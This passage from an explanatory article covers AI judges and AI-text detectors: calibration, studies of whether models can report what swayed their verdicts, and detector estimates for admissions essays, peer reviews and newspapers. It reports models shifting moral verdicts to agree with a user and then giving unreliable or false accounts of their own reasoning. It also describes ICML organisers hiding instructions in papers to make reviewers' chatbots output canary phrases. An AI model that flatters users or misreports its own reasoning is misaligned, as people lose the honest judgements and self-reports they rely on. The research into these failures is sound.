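of the time. The four judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, so their accuracy could not exceed 72.3%. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8% and could not exceed 60.6%. If such a judge reported 90% confidence on average, it would be overconfident whatever readers thought of the texts. Passing the test would not show that a judge is well calibrated.

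Some current models give useful confidence estimates on questions of authorship, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when naming authors. That does not mean an applicant can trust a model's claim to be "90% sure" that a cover letter is good, because the applicant has no record of how often such claims match recruiters' views.

### Asking what influenced the verdict

A user who has mentioned an opinion may ask whether it affected the chatbot's answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) checks the chatbot's reply to that question by running the conversation without the opinion. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B moral dilemmas from Reddit, with three neutral wordings of the question and five answers to each. They kept only the dilemmas on which the model answered consistently, then added a user opinion opposing its verdict and collected five more answers. The opinion had evidently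 changed the verdict if at least four of these answers adopted the user's view, and had not if at least four kept the original view.

In one case, someone asked whether it was wrong not to tip when collecting food. The model answered "no" in 14 of 15 neutral runs, but "yes" in four of five runs where the user said the person was in the wrong. The researchers then asked the model whether its conclusion would have changed if the user had given no opinion.

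The model's answers to that question separated swayed verdicts from unswayed ones with an AUROC of 0.754, which is better than guessing but far from dependable. Training a separate "observer" role within the same model to answer questions about its behaviour raised the figure to 0.863. Honesty training combined with a prompt asking for honesty did about as well (0.868). The test covered one model, only clear-cut cases, and verdicts on moral dilemmas, so the figures may differ for verdicts on writing.

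These AUROCs are based on the probabilities the observer assigns to each possible answer, which chatbot users normally don't see. When the observer reasoned first and then stated a percentage, its average AUROC across five tests was 0.823, compared with 0.907 using the probabilities. The researchers suspect that a stated percentage is too coarse to convey all the information in the probabilities.

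It is unclear whether models have any special knowledge of what influenced them. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored below 0.70 on average, which suggests that the observer benefited from access to Qwen's internal workings. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, but each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well when trained on the other's data. Differences in the studies' models or training methods could explain the conflict.

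*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found some real but unreliable self-knowledge. When researchers planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1's internal state, the model detected and named it about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In another test, they inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model said the word was an accident. When they also planted the concept of bread in its earlier internal state, the model said it had intended the word. This second account depended on the model's internal state but was still false, because the model had never chosen the word.

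Asking a model "were you biased?" produces weak evidence. Ordinary training rewards correct statements about the world more than correct statements about the model itself, and a plausible denial is easy to compose. Suppose an opinion swayed 300 of a model's 1,000 verdicts, and the model answers "yes" for 180 of those but also for 175 of the other 700. Of its 645 "no" answers, 120 are false. A "no" lowers the chance that the verdict was swayed only from 30% to 19%, and a "yes" raises it only to 51%. Asking "are you sure?" has the same weakness, and the question can also change the answer.

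Rerunning a model with part of the request changed produces new evidence about why it wrote what it did. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. A reader could have guessed at many other causes, and only the rerun could distinguish between them.

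The applicant can do the same by opening a new conversation, pasting both versions of her letter without saying who wrote them or which she prefers, and repeating the request in both orders. She should also repeat the original request several times, so that she doesn't mistake random variation for an effect of her opinion. If the verdict changes only when she reveals her preference, the preference probably caused the change.

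The rerun cannot correct the chatbot's bias toward its own phrasing, because that phrasing is still in the rewritten letter. She needs another judge, and a model from a different company is an easy first step. That model's preferences can also affect the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges on a panel altered 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. Someone who recruits for similar jobs can tell her how the letter reads to its intended audience.

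## Detectors and AI judges in actual use

When an institution runs a detector on the texts it receives, nobody knows who really wrote most of them. The detector gives the share of texts it flags, which is not the share an AI wrote. As before, let b be the base rate, c the share of AI texts caught and f the false-positive rate. Then

share flagged = b × c + (1 − b) × f

and, solving for the share that is AI-written,

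b = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

Researchers can estimate f, the share of human texts a detector wrongly flags, by running it on similar texts from before ChatGPT. They can't estimate c, the share of AI texts it catches, in the same way, because they don't know which recent texts an AI wrote. Suppose a detector flags 30% of this year's application essays and 1% of old ones. If it catches 95% of AI essays, about 31% of this year's essays are AI-written. If it catches only 60%, because applicants edit what the chatbot gives them, about 49% are.

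The old texts are also an imperfect guide to f, because human writing changes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction, published between 1982 and 2026. The words in them were already becoming longer and more complex before authors could use chatbots.

### Admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated applications from 2020 to 2022 as free of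 AI.

They counted an applicant as an AI user if GPTZero labelled at least one essay "AI written" with high confidence. They also tried looser definitions and a second detector, Pangram. The table shows the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay:

| What counts as a flag | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI", high confidence | 0.5–1.4% | 21.8% | 45.1% | 56.1% |
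| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 4.7–6.8% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.2–0.5% | 17.4% | 35.3% | 45.9% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3–11.9% | 47.1% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

False positives can explain very little of the 56.1%, since the same rule flagged only about 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT. It flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of individual essays in the early years and 29.4% in 2025.

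Counting "mixed" labels as AI use raises the 2025 estimate to 75.6% but makes false flags several times as common. Even so, if about 6% of applicants who used no AI would be flagged, roughly 74% must have used some. The program also banned partial use, so this looser definition fits its rule better, but the false flags make it a poor basis for accusing anyone.

The strict estimate depends on the detector. Isley and colleagues conclude that a majority of applicants in 2025 submitted an essay written mainly by AI, but only GPTZero's labels support this, not Pangram's. Both detectors had very low false-positive rates on the old essays, so they probably differ in how much AI text they miss or in how they label essays that a person and an AI both worked on.

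Pangram's looser measure also rose before AI use could have become common, from 7.2% of applicants in 2021 to 11.9% in 2022. A rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Some applicants may have used an older writing tool, or ChatGPT on the day it was released, or human essays may have been changing. The rise is a reason to be cautious about "mixed" labels, but it is far too small to explain the 2025 figures.

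In 2025, 69.3% of international applicants were flagged, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged older essays by international applicants or people who had taken an English test more often than those by others. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in AI use, unlike the false flags on TOEFL essays in 2023.

The researchers removed headers, formatting and the essay questions before scoring the essays. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from "AI" to another label. An admissions officer who uploads an applicant's whole file could get an "AI" label that the applicant's own words would not have produced.

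### The admissions penalty

In 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission to the program. When Isley and colleagues adjusted for nearly 400 other facts about the applicants, including grades, test scores, work history and letters of recommendation, the difference shrank to 1.5 points per essay, so most of the original gap came from other differences between the two groups. Applicants with flagged essays had 2.32 of them on average, so the adjusted difference for a typical applicant in this group was about 3.5 points.

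When the researchers also adjusted for the quality of the essays, the penalty grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for a typical user. They reason that AI improves essays, which hides part of the penalty. But the quality scores came from another language model, GPT-5 mini. Its scores, weighted to match the ratings of five admissions officers, correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average. If GPT-5 mini overrates AI prose, the adjustment compares AI essays with human essays that are actually better, so it exaggerates the penalty.

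The admissions office did not use a detector, so a detector score cannot have caused the penalty. The officers may have recognised AI prose themselves. To test this, the researchers showed the five officers up to 100 essays each, half of them flagged by GPTZero, and asked how likely each was to be AI-written. The officers' answers predicted GPTZero's labels with an AUROC of 0.70. One officer gave nearly every essay the same answer.

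The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-generated. For each step up the six-step suspicion scale, the quality mark fell by about 0.11 points out of six, after adjusting for the essay's measured quality and the applicant's background. GPTZero's label made no measurable difference once the officer's suspicion was taken into account. This suggests that people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may also get lower marks.

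Suspicion may not have lowered the marks. The researchers did not assign it at random, as they could have done with an author label, so a vague or impersonal essay might have caused both the suspicion and the low mark. The admissions figures have the same problem. Applicants who are less interested in the program may be more likely to use AI and may also make a weaker impression in ways that 400 measurements don't capture. The evidence is consistent with a modest penalty for prose that looks AI-written, but it cannot establish the penalty's size or cause.

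The program overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results, so Isley and colleagues did not analyse admissions for 2025.

### Estimates for peer reviews and newspapers

Peer reviews are a popular subject for such estimates because some conferences publish them. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that his company's detector labelled 15,899 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran the detector on the conference's 2022 reviews, and it labelled none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI.

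Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, found a similar rise using their own classifier, trained on reviews from 2021 and AI-generated counterparts. It flagged 0.1% of a sample of ICLR reviews from 2022 and 20.0% of those from 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the figure rose from zero to 12.3%. All the AI-generated training reviews came from one DeepSeek model and one prompt, so the classifier may miss reviews by other models.

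Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish reviews they wrote themselves, and a check on old reviews cannot show how a detector treats these. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish reviews from 2017 or earlier. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. Saha and colleagues therefore doubt the 21% figure.

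But polishing alone can't account for much of it. Pangram caught 98.3% of their fully AI-generated reviews. Even if reviewers had polished every other ICLR review with AI, the formula above would put the share of fully AI-generated reviews at about 19%. Reviews in which a person supplied the main points and an AI expanded them are a larger source of doubt. In Saha and colleagues' version of these reviews, the AI turned about 163 words of notes into 679 words of prose. Such a review expresses the reviewer's opinions, but most of the text a detector analyzes was written by AI.

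Other detectors are much more sensitive to polishing, and their estimates differ accordingly. *Twice-Told Critiques* (November 2026) compares two of them on 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards. MELD flagged 37.1% of the reviews and GigaCheck 14.3%, with a kappa of only 0.34 between them. Of the human reviews that an AI had polished without changing any points, MELD flagged 39.5% and GigaCheck 7.7%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as an AI-written review.

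In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 4.0% mixed. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. Two of the researchers work for Pangram.

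The false-positive rate for news is 0.001% according to Pangram and 0.08% according to Jabarian and Imas. Even at the higher rate, only about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false positives. Those rates may not apply to the "mixed" label, though. A newer version of Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT "AI", but it labelled 1.4% to 2.8% either "AI" or "mixed". If news articles are similar, false positives could make up a large part of the 4.0% labelled "mixed" but would hardly change the 5.2% labelled "AI".

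Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles, and it partly supported Pangram's results. Its labels matched Pangram's for 98.4% of the articles Pangram had labelled human but only 78.4% of those Pangram had labelled AI-generated. The researchers think most of the disagreement comes from how the two tools treat mixed text. They make no claim about who wrote any particular article, which is sensible because an estimate for thousands of articles can be nearly right even when some of the individual labels are wrong.

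### Evidence behind rejections and accusations

The organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers because their authors had broken a ban on using AI to review other people's work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers identified the violations without relying on a detector's score. They hid instructions in each paper sent to reviewers under the ban, telling any chatbot given the file to include two phrases, drawn at random from about 170,000, in its output. They then searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instructions and quoted them.

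The organisers calculated that the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews was about one in 10,000. A style-based detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 53 reviews in a collection of that size. Because the ban covered any use of a chatbot, the organisers only needed the planted phrases to show that a reviewer had given the paper to one, not how much of the review the chatbot had written.

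The method missed most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, but in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. Reviewers could avoid detection by giving the model only their own notes or by deleting the odd phrases.

A third machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, did use a detector, and Saha and colleagues report that its 2026 track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial use of AI. Pangram scored each paper in 100-word sections, and the organisers required it to flag at least half of them. They also considered what authors had declared about their use of AI and looked for suspicious submission patterns.

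Requiring many flagged sections protects authors who only polished their text, if errors in different sections are independent. If Pangram wrongly flagged 3% of polished sections, a polished paper with 40 sections would have about one flagged section on average, and 20 flagged sections would be almost impossible. But a detector's errors on one author's writing are probably not independent. Saha and colleagues could not test this because their reviews were too short, and they draw no conclusion about whether the rejections were right.

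In publishing, a dispute may end without anyone establishing who wrote the text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, sent a sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw told the client that she had written it herself but did not pursue the matter, and the client hired someone else. McGraw believes the detectors cost her the job, but the client told NPR that she had based her decision on experience and fit. No one produced drafts or a version history, so McGraw's word is the only evidence against the detectors' scores.

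McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas so that her writing looks more human.

Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in February 2023, when the monthly number had doubled from about 1,100 in 2021. He doesn't screen manuscripts with a detector, though he thinks some tools could help busy editors who check the results. In his view, submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". That protects a writer's reputation from a false flag, but a wrongly flagged writer may never find out and so cannot offer drafts as evidence.

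### AI feedback on peer reviews

Conferences and journals have also begun to use AI as a judge. In the largest trial, at ICLR 2025, an AI judged the reviews rather than the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built the system from five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then suggested improvements that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see. Checking each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

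The researchers chose about half of 44,831 reviews at random to receive feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Being chosen for feedback made a review 14 words longer on average. It had no clear effect on the conference's acceptance rate (32.3% against 30.8%, a difference that could be due to chance).

Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. This overstates the benefit for a typical review, because the pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The length of the revised reviews may also have influenced the two researchers. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. The trial is good evidence that reviewers will act on an AI's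 comments, but weaker evidence that the reviews became more useful to authors.

In follow-up surveys and interviews for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers saw both opportunities and tensions. According to Kim and colleagues, the reviewers weighed the time saved against worries about fairness and accountability.

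### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned it entirely, and the other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, then compared their reviews of the same 940 papers.

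The scores the two groups gave differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 1 to 6. In a separate comparison, the researchers applied the ban to a random tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of those papers and 26.5% of the rest. Reviews of papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers overseeing the process rated those reviews very slightly higher. Adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings.

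The experiment measured the effect of a policy that many reviewers ignored. Pangram labelled 48.2% of reviews in the randomly assigned ban group as human-written, compared with 35.4% in the permissive group. If those labels are right, the policy changed the text of only about 13 reviews in every 100. The margin of error on the scores was about ±0.07 points, so AI could have moved the scores in those 13 reviews by about half a point (0.07 / 0.13) without the experiment detecting it.

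The survey suggests a much bigger change in behaviour, since 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using AI, compared with 22.5% under the ban. On those figures, the undetected effect could be only about 0.1 points. The measures differ partly because two-thirds of the reviewers who used AI did so to understand the paper, which doesn't show in the review's wording. Some reviewers under the ban may also have hidden their use, and Pangram may have labelled some legitimate edits as AI. Without knowing who used AI and how, even a randomised experiment leaves a wide range of possible effects.

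Emi found that ICLR reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement to a flattering chatbot. But the reason may be that generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. The ICML experiment, which removes such differences between reviewers, found no increase in scores, though it can't rule out a moderate one.

### AI checks at economics journals

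Leading economics journals adopted Refine.ink, a commercial AI refereeing service, in 2026. Popov describes it as an intermediate step that assesses a manuscript's technical quality before publication. His experiment with file names tested general chatbots' judgements of writing quality, so it does not measure how well Refine.ink finds technical errors.

An editor or author can check each alleged error against the manuscript, but a manuscript that passes may still contain errors the service missed.

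### Current rules

Isley and colleagues note that few universities have formal guidelines on AI in applications. The program they studied clearly banned AI but had no systematic way to detect violations. In Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, the researcher Brian Jabarian recommends that schools set a low false-positive rate, partly so that they don't punish students for correcting their grammar with AI. Websites that screen restaurant reviews could accept more false flags, since a mistake there does less harm.

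Conferences have more detailed policies. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any language model use and holds them responsible for the output. According to Emi, its reviewers may use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review may violate the code of ethics. Saha and colleagues argue that no conference can enforce this distinction with current detectors. At the scale of NeurIPS 2025, which had more than 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate on polished reviews could produce 2,250 false accusations. A complete ban avoids these false accusations, because polishing then breaks the rule too, but it forbids help that many reviewers find useful.

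Russell and colleagues examined 200 newspaper articles and found no public AI policy at the newspapers that published 186 of them. Twelve articles came from newspapers that allowed AI under stated conditions, and two came from newspapers that prohibited it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach by requiring AI companies to put machine-readable marks on AI output. Popov notes that this requirement has applied since 2026, and he expects editors to be able to check for the marks. A mark would be better evidence than a style score that some of the text came from an AI. It would not show whether the AI had supplied the ideas or corrected the grammar, and the absence of a mark would prove little.
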